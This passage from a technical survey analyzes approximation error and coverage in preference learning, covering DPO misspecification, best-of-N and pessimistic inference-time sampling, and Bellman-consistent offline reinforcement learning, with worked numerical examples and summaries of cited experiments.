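The main theorem of Huang and colleagues assumes that the policy class contains the optimum of the new penalized value under the true reward. This is equivalent to assuming that the implicit reward class contains the true reward up to a shift for each prompt. With β tuned to the comparator π_c, the regret is then at most a constant times

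V_max · exp(2R_max) · √(C(π_c) log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Here R_max bounds the true reward, V_max bounds differences in implicit reward, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. If the learner sets β without knowing C(π_c), the bound contains C(π_c) instead of its square root.

The theorem does not cover a policy class that lacks the target policy. Huang and colleagues warn that clipping each policy's implicit reward to a fixed range can cause this problem, because the true reward matches the implicit one only after an unknown shift. Their algorithm clips differences between implicit rewards instead.

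Their proof uses the assumption to show that the fitted reward is accurate on the data. The rest of the argument also works with approximation error. Let γ be the root mean square centered error of the implicit reward on responses from π_ref, from whatever source. The output policy π̂ maximizes its own penalized implicit reward over all policies, including those outside the class. Two applications of the change-of-distribution inequality therefore give

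regret ≤ γ√(C(π_c) − 1) + (3/2)β(C(π_c) − 1) + γ√(C(π̂) − 1) − (β/2)(C(π̂) − 1).

The last two terms contain the output policy's coefficient, but together they never exceed γ²/(2β), because the penalty grows faster than the error bound. Hence

regret ≤ γ√(C(π_c) − 1) + (3/2)β(C(π_c) − 1) + γ²/(2β).

The best β gives about 2.7 · γ√(C(π_c) − 1). With the χ² penalty, the multiplier on approximation error therefore depends only on the comparator, as it does with the explicit penalty in one-step problems.

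This choice of β is proportional to γ, so, like the earlier penalties, it must not shrink to zero as the dataset grows. With γ = 0.05 and C(π_c) = 2, the best β is about 0.029, which gives a bound of 0.14. If the learner reduces β to 0.001 because the dataset is large, the last term alone is 1.25, which exceeds the entire reward range of 0 to 1.

Changing β also changes the approximation error γ, because the implicit reward is βφ(z). With a smaller β, the network must shift probabilities further to represent the same reward differences, and it may be unable to. A developer therefore can't measure γ once and then tune β to it.

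### How pair counts determine the fitted reward

Gopalan and colleagues study what DPO does with unlimited data when its reward class is misspecified. Writing p_r for the preference probability under reward r, they show that exact DPO picks the implicit reward q that minimizes

Σ n(x, y₁, y₂) · KL(p_r(y₁ preferred to y₂) ‖ p_q(y₁ preferred to y₂)).

The sum runs over prompts and pairs of responses, and the weight n(x, y₁, y₂) is the number of times that pair is compared in the dataset. If some implicit reward matches every preference probability, the weights do not matter as long as the comparisons connect all responses. If none does, DPO fits frequently compared pairs well at the expense of the others, so the weights can determine which response it favors.

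Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is uniform (θ = 0). Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are t, −t and 0, where t = βθ. Both A and B are truly better than C, but the class can't raise both above C. Each pair alone would lead to a different fit:

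- A and C differ by 1, which requires t = 1.
- B and C differ by 2, which requires t = −2.
- A is worse than B by 1, which requires t = −0.5.

The table shows the policy that DPO finds for several mixtures of comparisons, with β = 1 and unlimited data.

| Comparisons in the data | t | Probability of B | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| Almost all A–C | 1.00 | 9% | 0.85 |
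| 80% A–C, 10% each of the others | 0.31 | 24% | 0.91 |
| Equal shares | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
| Almost all A–B | −0.50 | 51% | 1.20 |
| Almost all B–C | −2.00 | 87% | 1.75 |

If the other two pairs split the remaining data equally, DPO lowers the probability of the best response once A–C comparisons exceed about 65% of the data. The trained policy is then worse than the starting policy, even though every preference probability in the data is correct. A two-stage learner given the true reward and searching the same policy class would choose t ≈ −1, which gives a mean reward of 1.42.

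Gopalan and colleagues conclude that all-policy coverage does not guarantee that DPO reaches the optimal policy. For example, when the reference policy gives each of three responses a probability of one third, no density ratio exceeds 3, but DPO can prefer A to B.

This result is consistent with the upper bound of Song and colleagues. When nearly all comparisons are A–C, the implicit rewards are 1, −1 and 0, and the root mean square centered error under the uniform reference policy is √2 (about 1.41). Good coverage keeps the multiplier small, but the error that the multiplier applies to is larger than the difference in reward between the best and second-best responses.

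The reversal in this example also depends on selective pairing, which gives the three pairs unequal shares. If both responses in each pair came independently from the uniform reference policy, as Song and colleagues assume, the shares would be equal and DPO would move towards B. It would still stop at t = −0.43, where the penalized value is 1.11, below the 1.15 that the class can achieve. All-policy coverage of single responses therefore does not ensure that DPO reaches the best penalized value in the class, even when the pairs have equal shares.

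The reversal is another case in which an error that is small on the data distribution grows under a new one. Suppose 98% of comparisons are between A and C, and the other two pairs make up 1% each. DPO then chooses t ≈ 0.91, and its root mean square error on reward differences, averaged over the pairs in the data, is about 0.41. Its error on the difference between B and C is 2.9, about seven times as large.

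Two-stage training depends on these weights only through its reward model. With a strong penalty and an accurate reward model, Gopalan and colleagues' formula for the two-stage policy amounts to a least-squares projection of the true reward onto the implicit reward class, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities instead of the pair counts. In the example, this projection gives t = −0.5 whatever pairs the annotators saw. If the reward model were misspecified, the two-stage policy would again depend on the pair counts.

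Their proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty keeps these numbers close to combinations that would not change the two-stage policy when β is large. In the example, the numbers for A and B must be equal. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) are then the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the added numbers supply. AuxDPO therefore also finds t = −0.5.

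Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's gain is large, but the test doesn't show how much of it came from reducing misspecification, because nobody knows the true reward or its distance from the implicit reward class.

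### Errors that do not change the policy

The distance between the implicit reward and the true reward can also overstate misspecification. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, studies annotators whose choice probabilities are an unknown increasing function of the reward difference, not necessarily logistic. The learner seeks the policy with the highest mean reward within a fixed divergence from π_ref.

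Suppose annotators are more consistent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes and choose y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(2(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))). With a sufficiently flexible policy class, DPO then learns 2r instead of r. The reward error may be large, but 2r ranks all policies the same way r does. If the developer rescales the learned reward until the policy has the required divergence, the resulting policy is the same as for r.

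Kallus therefore uses a distance that ignores both per-prompt shifts and overall scale. Let h = log(π/π_ref) for a learned policy, and let h* be the same quantity for the target policy. For a KL constraint, the distance is

ρ(h) = the smallest root mean square of a·h(x, y) − b(x) − h*(x, y),

where the average is over responses from π_ref and the minimum is over all a > 0 and all functions b of the prompt. Kallus proves that, after rescaling to the required divergence, the average difference in probability between the learned policy and the target is at most a constant times ρ(h).

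This theorem assumes that the class contains the target policy, but ρ is well defined without that assumption. The smallest value of ρ over the class is a natural measure of approximation error for this goal. This measure includes only errors that rescaling and per-prompt shifts can't remove.

In the three-response example, all negative values of t give one policy after rescaling, and all positive values give another. The difference between t = −0.43 and t = −2 is therefore harmless, but changing the sign of t reverses the preference between A and B. Some approximation error remains even for negative t, because rescaling cannot raise both A and B above C.

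Kallus's theory makes two coverage assumptions. The first bounds the ratio between a pair's probability under two independent draws from π_ref and its frequency in the dataset. Because this bound applies to pairs, it is sensitive to selective comparisons. The second requires every response that π_ref can give to have at least some fixed probability. This minimum is tiny for long answers, and the theorem does not specify how its constant depends on the minimum.

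Kallus tested the approach in a simulation with ten responses per prompt and 1,000 comparisons. DPO performed well when choices followed the logistic function, but its mean reward fell as choices departed from that function. The best of Kallus's three methods, which estimates the choice function together with the policy, continued to perform about as well as it had under the logistic function.

### An ensemble in place of a known data distribution

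The guarantee for χPO assumes that the compared responses come from π_ref, whose probabilities the learner can compute. Many preference datasets instead contain responses from several models, some of them proprietary. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEPO, a method that does not need these probabilities.

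PEPO splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each. The loss resembles DPO's but shifts the logistic function so that a smaller reward difference is enough to explain each choice. The shift is larger where the data are less certain. After correcting the policies so that their implicit rewards share a common baseline, PEPO weights each response by the lowest probability any of them assigns to it.

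Without that correction, if one policy gives two responses probabilities of 90% and 10% and another gives each 50%, the lowest values are 50% and 10%. PEPO then gives the responses probabilities of about 83% and 17%. For long responses, PEPO can't add up the weights of all possible responses, so it samples one from a single policy and accepts it with probability equal to its weight divided by its probability under that policy. This takes about 1.7 samples on average in the example, and more when the policies disagree more.

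Barla and colleagues prove a bound with a single-policy coefficient in the tabular setting, where the numbers of prompts and responses are finite and the class contains every policy, so there is no approximation error. They also report gains over DPO for language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but the theorem does not cover these models.

With a limited class, the policies in the ensemble can all make the same error. In the three-response example, large random subsets would all have nearly the same shares of A–C, B–C and A–B comparisons, so every policy would converge to the same t, and taking the lowest probability would change nothing. If A–C comparisons dominated, PEPO would favor A over B just as DPO does, unless the shift in its loss were large enough to cancel the preference for A.

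## Picking the best of several sampled responses with an imperfect reward model

A developer can also use a reward model without retraining the language model. In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N responses to a prompt from a base model and returns the one with the highest fitted reward. The developer chooses only among these N responses, so N limits how far the output can move from the base model.

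*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this method and a pessimistic alternative. It takes the reward model as given and assumes only a bound on the model's average error, so the guarantees hold whether or not any reward class contains the true reward.

For a fixed prompt, let π_ref be the base model. The true reward r and the fitted reward r̂ lie between 0 and R_max. Let γ be the root mean square of r̂ − r over responses sampled from π_ref, so γ includes both estimation and approximation error. C(π) is the mean-square density ratio from the first section, with π_ref as the data distribution.

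### How N limits the reward error

Best-of-N can return a response only if it appears among the N draws. The probability of that is at most N times its probability in a single draw. The density ratio between best-of-N and the base model is therefore at most N, and so is C(π). By the change-of-distribution inequality, the mean fitted reward of best-of-N differs from its mean true reward by at most √N · γ.

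An exact calculation improves this slightly. Suppose no two responses have the same fitted reward, and one of the N draws scores higher than a fraction u of the base model's responses. It is selected if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has probability uᴺ⁻¹. Its density ratio is therefore Nuᴺ⁻¹, and the mean square of this ratio is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. The error can still grow in proportion to √N.

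In an example from Huang and colleagues, one bad response has probability 1/(2N) for a given N. The reward model ranks it first and overrates it by √N · γ or 1, whichever is smaller. Best-of-N returns the bad response whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens at least 39% of the time.

### Too few samples and too many

To compete with a comparator policy π_c, best-of-N must draw responses as good as the comparator's. The proof measures this with an imaginary procedure called rejection sampling. It goes through the N draws and accepts each response with probability w/M, where w = π_c/π_ref and M is a cap on w. If w exceeds M, it always accepts. The first accepted response approximately follows π_c, with two sources of error:

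- The cap removes some of the comparator's probability. Call this lost probability L(M). It is at most C(π_c)/M.
- The procedure may reject all N draws. If L(M) is at most one half, the probability of this is at most exp(−N/(2M)).

Given the same draws, best-of-N returns a response with at least as high a fitted reward as the one that rejection sampling accepts. Its regret therefore comes only from these two failures and from the reward model's errors under the two procedures. With M = N/log(4R_max²/γ²) and N at least 2C(π_c) log(4R_max²/γ²), the result is

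regret ≤ R_max · C(π_c) · log(4R_max²/γ²)/N + √N · γ + 2√C(π_c) · γ + γ.

The first term falls as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a response as good as the comparator's. The second term rises, because more draws give the reward model more chances to pick a response that it overrates. Ignoring logarithms, the best N is of order (R_max · C(π_c)/γ)^(2/3), which gives a regret of order

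(R_max · C(π_c) · γ²)^(1/3).

More preference data can reduce γ only as far as the approximation error, so the best N in this bound also stops growing.

The smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is lower. For any achievable C of at least 16, and any algorithm that uses only base-model samples, their probabilities and their fitted rewards, Huang and colleagues construct a problem where the algorithm's regret is at least ¼√C · γ against some comparator with C(π_c) ≤ C. The problem's reward model gives every response a reward of zero, so it provides no information. If the algorithm's output strays far from the base model, it moves toward responses with low true reward, and the base model does better. If the output stays close, it does worse than some other policy with better coverage of the good responses.

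Dividing γ by 10 divides this lower limit by 10 but the best-of-N bound by only about 4.6. A better proof can't close this gap, because for every N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which C(π_c) is constant up to logarithms and best-of-N has regret of at least order γ^(2/3). This rules out a better general rule for choosing N from γ and C(π_c). But the problem depends on N, so a developer who can measure true rewards on one task may still find an N that works well there.

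### When best-of-N is nearly optimal

The gap disappears if the comparator's largest density ratio, C_max, is close to C(π_c). Setting M = C_max in the proof removes none of the comparator's probability, and the bound becomes

regret ≤ R_max · exp(−N/C_max) + √N · γ + 2√C(π_c) · γ + γ/2.

Sampling about N = C_max · log(R_max/γ) responses then gives regret of order √C_max · γ, up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues call this condition uniform coverage, but it is still a form of single-policy coverage because it concerns only the comparator.

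When answers are either correct or incorrect and the comparator is the base model restricted to correct answers, both coefficients equal 1/p, where p is the probability that the base model answers correctly.

In other cases, C(π_c) and C_max differ greatly. Suppose the responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the base model gives response i with probability 3/4ⁱ. The comparator gives response i with probability 1/2ⁱ for i up to 21, and with 2²¹ times its base probability for larger i. Then C(π_c) is 8, but C_max is about 2.1 million.

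### A pessimistic sampler

The pessimistic alternative separates the two roles of N. It aims to sample from the policy that maximizes

(mean fitted reward) − β · (C(π) − 1)/2.

The second term is the χ² penalty that χPO uses in training. Here the penalty needs no training, because the best policy has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max{(r̂(x, y) − λ)/β, 0}.

The constant λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with fitted rewards below λ get probability zero, and above λ the density ratio rises linearly with the fitted reward. The algorithm has three steps:

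1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average of max{(r̂ − λ)/β, 0} over these responses is 1.
3. Draw new responses one at a time, and accept each with probability equal to its density ratio divided by (R_max − λ)/β, the largest value that the ratio can take. Return the first accepted response. If all N are rejected, return one more draw from the base model.

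No response's probability can rise by more than a factor of about 1 + R_max/β, however large N is, so a rare response with a very high fitted reward can't dominate the output. The cap also keeps the number of draws needed for rejection sampling manageable. A KL penalty allows exponentially large probability ratios, so it could require far more draws.

The argument used for χPO also bounds the regret of the exact penalized policy:

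regret ≤ γ√(C(π_c) − 1) + (β/2)(C(π_c) − 1) + γ²/(2β).

Choosing β = γ/√(C(π_c) − 1) then gives

regret ≤ 2γ√(C(π_c) − 1),

which is the bound that Lee and colleagues prove for an explicit penalty. Huang and colleagues show that the sampled version achieves the same order, √C(π_c) · γ, with roughly R_max√C(π_c)/γ draws. This matches the lower limit up to a constant.

As with χPO, the multiplier depends only on the comparator. For a fixed β, the first bound holds against every comparator at once. But the best β depends on γ and C(π_c), and the developer may know neither.

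The sampler needs on the order of 1/γ draws, somewhat more than the order γ^(−2/3) that best-of-N needs. This is also unavoidable, because with fewer than about 1/γ draws, every algorithm has regret of at least order 1/N on some problem, up to logarithmic factors.

### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, and that the reward model is wrong only about the rarest one.

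| Response | Base probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bad | 0.1% | 0 | 1 |

The mean squared error is 0.001, so γ is about 0.032. The comparator always gives the good response, and both of its coefficients are 10. Best-of-N returns the bad response if it is among the samples, and otherwise returns the good response if that was sampled. The table shows the regret of best-of-N and of the penalized policy with λ computed exactly.

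| Best-of-N | Regret | Penalized policy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| N = 1 | 0.72 | β = 0.2 | 0.43 |
| N = 10 | 0.28 | β = 0.08 | 0.010 |
| N = 44 | 0.042 | β = 0.0105 | 0.023 |
| N = 1,000 | 0.51 | β = 0.001 | 0.17 |
| N = 10,000 | 0.80 | β = 0.0002 | 0.80 |

The best N is 44. At N = 10,000, the bad response almost always appears, and best-of-N loses the full 0.8. At N = 1,000, the fitted reward overestimates the mean reward of best-of-N by 0.63. The bound √N · γ is 1.0 at this N. Using the exact mean-square ratio for responses without ties lowers the bound to about 0.71, so the error is close to the worst possible.

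The formula above gives β = 0.0105. Rejection sampling then accepts about one draw in 29, and extra draws don't increase the regret. The regret is 0.023, well below the bound of 0.19. For best-of-N with N = 44, the bound based on C_max is 0.44, about ten times the actual regret.

Pessimism still requires a suitable β. The policy often gives the ordinary response when β = 0.2 and always gives the bad one when β = 0.0002.

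### Experiments with small language models

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MATH (harder problems) and the college mathematics and chemistry questions in MMLU. They used four existing reward models and five base models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, they generated about 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them.

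The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to each base model, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B. OASST is the smallest of the four reward models and ARMO-RM the largest. Best-of-N used 8,192 draws, and the pessimistic sampler used the best β within the same budget.

| Base model and task | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimistic | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
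| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3.3% | +3.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20.1% | +10.3% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

With the OASST reward model, best-of-N often did worse than a single draw from the base model, and pessimism prevented this. As N grew, best-of-N's accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell, while the pessimistic sampler's accuracy kept rising. With ARMO-RM, pessimism sometimes reduced the gain. For one GSM8K prompt that Huang and colleagues examined, ARMO-RM gave its highest score to a correct answer, so a large N did no harm.

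The comparison favors the pessimistic sampler because its β was tuned and N was not. With a tuned N, the two methods performed similarly. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, whose answers are either right or wrong, which makes C_max and C(π_c) equal. The experiments therefore support the claim that too many draws can do harm, but they don't test the advantage the theory predicts when the two coefficients differ. A small test on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses another language model to compare open-ended answers, was too noisy to distinguish the methods.

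### Win rate instead of mean reward

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that the case against best-of-N depends on the goal. They measure a policy by its win rate, the probability that its response has a higher true reward than a fresh response from the base model, with ties counting half. They measure the reward model by its pairwise error ε_pw, roughly the share of response pairs from the base model that the reward model ranks incorrectly.

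The win-rate regret of best-of-N is then at most a constant times

N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + L(N/log(1/ε_pw)),

where L is the lost probability from the rejection-sampling argument. The multiplier is N instead of √N because ε_pw is an average of absolute errors, not a root mean square. With the best N, this matches a lower bound for all algorithms up to a logarithm. Since L(M) is at most C(π_c)/M, the regret is of order √(C(π_c) · ε_pw), again ignoring logarithms.

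Making N too large still does harm, so Sriraman and Block propose a simpler fix than the χ² penalty: draw N responses and return a random one from the top 1/M by fitted reward. This keeps the density ratio to at most about M, and the win-rate regret is at most a constant times L(M) + M · ε_pw + 1/N. In the three-response example with M = 10, the bad response makes up 1% of the top tenth. The loss in mean reward approaches 0.008 as N grows, lower than any value in the table. On other problems, the χ²-penalized policy's win-rate regret can be arbitrarily many times that of the top-1/M rule, even with the best β.

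The two papers are compatible because win rate depends only on how responses rank, so a rare response with an unusually high or low reward has little effect on it. Sriraman and Block also prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small regret in mean reward. Win rate is a natural goal when annotators supply only comparisons. It is less suitable when some errors are much worse than others, because a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one each count as one lost comparison.

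### A reward class on which pessimism fails

The methods above start from a reward model with a known error bound. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, instead ask when a learner can learn to pick good responses from labeled data alone. Their setting differs in several ways:

- Every response is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0).
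- The reward class contains the true reward, so there is no approximation error.
- The training data mark which of k sampled responses to each prompt are good.
- The base model gives a good response with at least some fixed probability p for essentially every prompt.

At test time, the learner sees k new responses and must pick a good one. If each response is good with probability p, about (1/p) · log(1/ε) responses are enough to include a good one with probability 1 − ε.

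The counterexample has infinitely many prompts, each with two responses, A and B. Each function in the class has exactly one exceptional prompt, where B is good and A may be good or bad. At every other prompt, A is good and B may be good or bad. The pessimistic learner keeps every function that agrees with the training data and gives each response the lowest reward that any of them assigns to it. For a prompt outside the training data, only A is good under some of the remaining functions and only B is good under others, so both responses get a reward of 0 and the learner has no basis for choosing between them.

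Yet it works to follow a simple rule of picking A whenever it is available, unless the training data show that A is bad for that prompt. The rule can fail only at the exceptional prompt, which the training data are likely to reveal unless it is too rare to matter much.

The learner fails because it takes the minimum separately for each response. This combines worst cases that never occur together in a single function, since no function makes A bad at more than one prompt. A learner that instead compared whole policies by their lowest total value would choose A at almost every unseen prompt.

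Hanneke and colleagues also give a general method, which learns to predict which response is good in pairs with one good and one bad response. At test time, it compares all pairs among the k responses and returns the response with the most wins. If it predicts every pair of a good and a bad response correctly, each good response beats all the bad ones and so has more wins than any of them. The method works exactly when the class has a finite alignment dimension. This dimension is the largest number of response pairs for which the class allows every combination of winners, with the winner good and the loser bad in each pair. It is 1 in the counterexample.

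The counterexample is consistent with the guarantee for the χ² sampler, which takes γ as given. It shows that good choices don't require a small γ. Suppose the base model gives A and B equally often, A is always good at the unseen prompts, and the reward model gives A a reward of 1 and B a reward of ½. Since B's true reward is 0 or 1, γ is about 0.35. A policy that always gives A has C(π) = 2, so the bound 2γ√(C(π_c) − 1) is about 0.71. The reward model still ranks A first every time, so greedy choice has no regret when both responses are available.

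## Value functions in multi-step offline reinforcement learning

In the problems so far, the learner fitted a reward function to judgments that depend directly on the reward. In most work on multi-step offline learning, the learner instead fits a value function, which predicts the total reward that will follow an action. A dataset of separate transitions from one state to the next does not contain this total, so the learner uses its own prediction for the next state as part of the regression target for the current one. This is called bootstrapping, and it creates approximation errors that one-step problems do not have. Theorists first used all-policy coverage coefficients to bound such errors.

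### The Bellman backup

A transition (s, a, r, s′) consists of a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. The value J(π) of a policy π is the mean of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. (Earlier sections used γ for an error or a slope.) If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), the effective number of steps, which is 100 for γ = 0.99. The distribution d_π now gives the discounted share of time that π spends at each state–action pair.

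Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The Bellman backup turns any function f into a new function:

(Tf)(s, a) = mean of r + γ · max f(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and the mean is over rewards and next states. Q* is the only function that equals its own backup, so the Bellman error f − Tf measures how far f is from being a solution. If f is within ε of Q* everywhere, its Bellman error is at most (1 + γ)ε. Conversely, a Bellman error of at most ε everywhere guarantees only that f is within ε/(1 − γ) of Q*.

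The residual of f on a recorded transition is f(s, a) − r − γ · max f(s′, a′). Chen and Jiang (2019) explain in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that fitting f by minimizing the mean squared residual fails when transitions are random, even with unlimited data. The mean squared residual equals the mean squared Bellman error plus γ² times the variance of the predicted next value, so minimizing it favors functions that predict similar values for all possible next states.

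Suppose a start state leads with equal probability to a winning state, which gives a reward of 1, or a losing state, which gives a reward of 0. Half the transitions in the data begin at the start state and a quarter at each of the others. Without discounting, two candidate functions compare as follows.

| Function | Start | Winning state | Losing state | Mean squared residual | Mean squared Bellman error |
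|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Compressed values | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.031 |

Minimizing the residual selects the wrong function. The minimax algorithm, which Chen and Jiang trace to a 2008 paper by Antos, Szepesvári and Munos, corrects for the variance with a second function g:

f̂ minimizes, over f, the maximum over g of [L(f; f) − L(g; f)],

where L(g; f) is the mean of (g(s, a) − r − γ · max f(s′, a′))². The best possible g is Tf, and its loss is exactly the variance term. In the example, the algorithm subtracts 0.125 from the first residual and about 0.031 from the second, which leaves the two Bellman errors.

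### Bellman completeness

The correction works only if the class from which the learner picks g contains Tf for every candidate f. When f and g come from the same class, this condition is called Bellman completeness. A limited class then has two approximation errors, both of which can be root mean squares over the data distribution:

- the realizability error ε_real, the smallest Bellman error of any function in the class
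- the completeness error ε_comp, the largest distance from the backup of any function in the class to the class itself.

The second is the inherent Bellman error. (Many papers state the squares of these quantities, so their bounds contain additional square roots.)

Enlarging a class never increases ε_real, but it can increase ε_comp. The class that contains only Q* is complete, because Q* is its own backup. If the learner adds another function h, the class stays complete only if it also contains the backup Th, its backup T²h, and so on.

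Chen and Jiang show how demanding completeness is for a class of functions that assign the same values to all states in a group. The class contains Q* if the states in each group have the same optimal value for each action. It is complete only if those states also have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each group. For example, two states could both have an optimal value of 5, one because of an immediate reward and the other because of a reward ten steps later. The class can still represent Q* if these states are grouped, but its inherent Bellman error can be large.

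Chen and Jiang conjectured that a function class containing Q* is not enough for efficient offline learning, even with good coverage. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) cites later lower bounds of this kind for linear functions. These bounds hold even when the class contains the value function of every policy and the data satisfy an all-policy coverage condition.

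### Why the minimax bound covers every greedy policy

Chen and Jiang credit the original concentrability coefficient to a 2003 paper by Munos. In their simplified version, C is the largest ratio between the data distribution and any distribution that some policy can produce at some step. The policy may change from one step to the next. With this C, the approximation term in their bound for the minimax algorithm is of order √C · (ε_real + ε_comp)/(1 − γ)².

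Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, remove one factor of 1/(1 − γ) and reduce the set of policies that C must cover. Their approximation term is

2√(2C) · (ε_real + ε_comp)/(1 − γ),

or of order ε√C/(1 − γ) when both errors are at most ε. Here C is the largest mean-square density ratio C(π_f) over all functions f in the class, where π_f is the greedy policy that always takes the action with the highest f. The comparator is the best of these greedy policies. To compete with a policy outside this set, such as the optimal one, the learner must include it in the maximum.

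The proof starts from a telescoping sum. For any policy π, the value that f predicts at the start minus the true value J(π) equals

E_{d_π}[f(s, a) − r − γf(s′, π)]/(1 − γ),

where f(s′, π) is the mean of f over the policy's next action. The predictions for all later states cancel, which leaves only the inconsistency at each step. The greedy policy π_f has the highest predicted value at the start, so

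J(π) − J(π_f) ≤ (E_{d_π}[Tf − f] + E_{d_{π_f}}[f − Tf])/(1 − γ).

The multi-step argument follows the greedy argument for one fitted reward, with Bellman errors in place of reward errors. The change-of-distribution inequality again gives a factor of √C(·) for each policy. Since the output policy depends on the fit, C must cover the greedy policy of every function in the class.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, C = 25 and both approximation errors are 0.01. Xie and Jiang's bound is then about 2.8, while the largest possible value is 10. With the same C, the earlier bound is about 34, which is useless because it exceeds that maximum.

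Their coefficient can also be smaller than one that compares distributions step by step. Suppose the states form a long chain with only one action, so the only possible policy produced the data. Their C is 1, as it should be when the distribution does not change. A step-by-step coefficient is at least 1/(1 − γ), because each state makes up only a small share of the data but has probability 1 at its own step.

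Even a well-designed dataset cannot always keep C small. Chen and Jiang consider a tree with A actions at each state and a depth of about 1/(1 − γ). Every leaf gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except one leaf where the probability is slightly higher. Finding that leaf takes a number of samples proportional to the number of leaves, even if the function class is realizable and complete and the learner chooses the data distribution. With two actions and 20 steps, there are about a million leaves, and any data distribution gives at least one of them a probability of at most one in a million.

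Other environments are easier. If what the learner observes depends on a small number of hidden states, some data distribution has a C no larger than the number of hidden states times the number of actions. For a robot in a grid of 100 cells with four actions, this is 400, although the robot may see millions of different camera images. (The result assumes that the current image is enough to predict what happens next.)

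### Searching for errors with density ratios

The minimax algorithm compares functions by their error on the data, so it can't tell whether an error is spread out or concentrated where some policy would go. Xie and Jiang analyze another learner that has a second class W of weight functions, intended to contain the density ratios d_π/μ of the greedy policies. It picks the f that minimizes

the largest value over w in W of |mean of w(s, a) · (r + γ · max f(s′, a′) − f(s, a))|.

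If w is the density ratio of π, this mean is the average Bellman error under π, the quantity in the regret inequality. Because the learner does not square the residuals, random transitions add no variance term on average, and the learner needs no function class for the Bellman backups.

In the one-prompt example from the first section, a reward function that is 0.5 too high on 1% of responses has the same data-averaged error, 0.05, as one that is 0.05 too high everywhere, so least squares ranks them equally. Their errors become 0.5 and 0.05 when weighted by the density ratio of the policy that always gives the rare response, so the second learner chooses the function that is 0.05 too high everywhere.

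The approximation term in its bound is 2/(1 − γ) times the sum of two errors, with no coverage coefficient. The first is the smallest weighted Bellman error that any f achieves against all w in W. The second measures how poorly members of W, or combinations of them, represent the true density ratios. If W contains exactly the true ratios, the first error is at most √C · ε_real, so this learner's bound is no worse than the minimax bound in its dependence on realizability error. It can be much better if the value function class contains a function that is accurate under every greedy policy.

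The coverage coefficient still multiplies the estimation error, because large weights make the averages noisy. The learner also needs a good class W of density ratios, which depend on how each policy moves through the environment. If W contains functions that are not the ratio of any policy, the learner may reject a good value function f because of errors that no policy would encounter.

### Pessimism with Bellman-consistent functions

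Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replace the all-policy coefficient with one for the comparator only. Their algorithm uses a separate backup for each policy, (T^π f)(s, a) = mean of r + γf(s′, π), and has three steps:

1. For each policy π in a policy class Π, keep every function f in the value class whose estimated squared Bellman error under T^π is below a threshold. The estimate subtracts the loss of the best g, as in the minimax algorithm.
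2. Find the lowest value that any of these functions predicts for π at the start state.
3. Output the policy whose lowest predicted value is highest.

Taking the minimum over value functions resembles planning against the least favorable reward. Each value function must be nearly consistent from one step to the next, and the learner takes the minimum only at the start state. A learner that subtracts a separate penalty at every state can be more pessimistic, because it may combine low values that no single consistent function has at once.

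The coverage coefficient compares Bellman errors under the comparator with those on the data:

C_B(π) = max over f of E_{d_π}[(f − T^π f)²] / E_μ[(f − T^π f)²].

It never exceeds the largest density ratio, and can be much smaller if the functions in the class generalize from covered to uncovered states. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret against any comparator π_c in Π is at most a constant times

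(√C_B(π_c)/(1 − γ)) · (V_max√(log(|F||Π|/δ)/n) + ε_real + ε_comp),

where |F| and |Π| are the sizes of the two classes and V_max is the largest possible value. If a policy in Π produced the data, its coefficient is 1, so the learned policy is nearly as good as that policy when the approximation errors are small.

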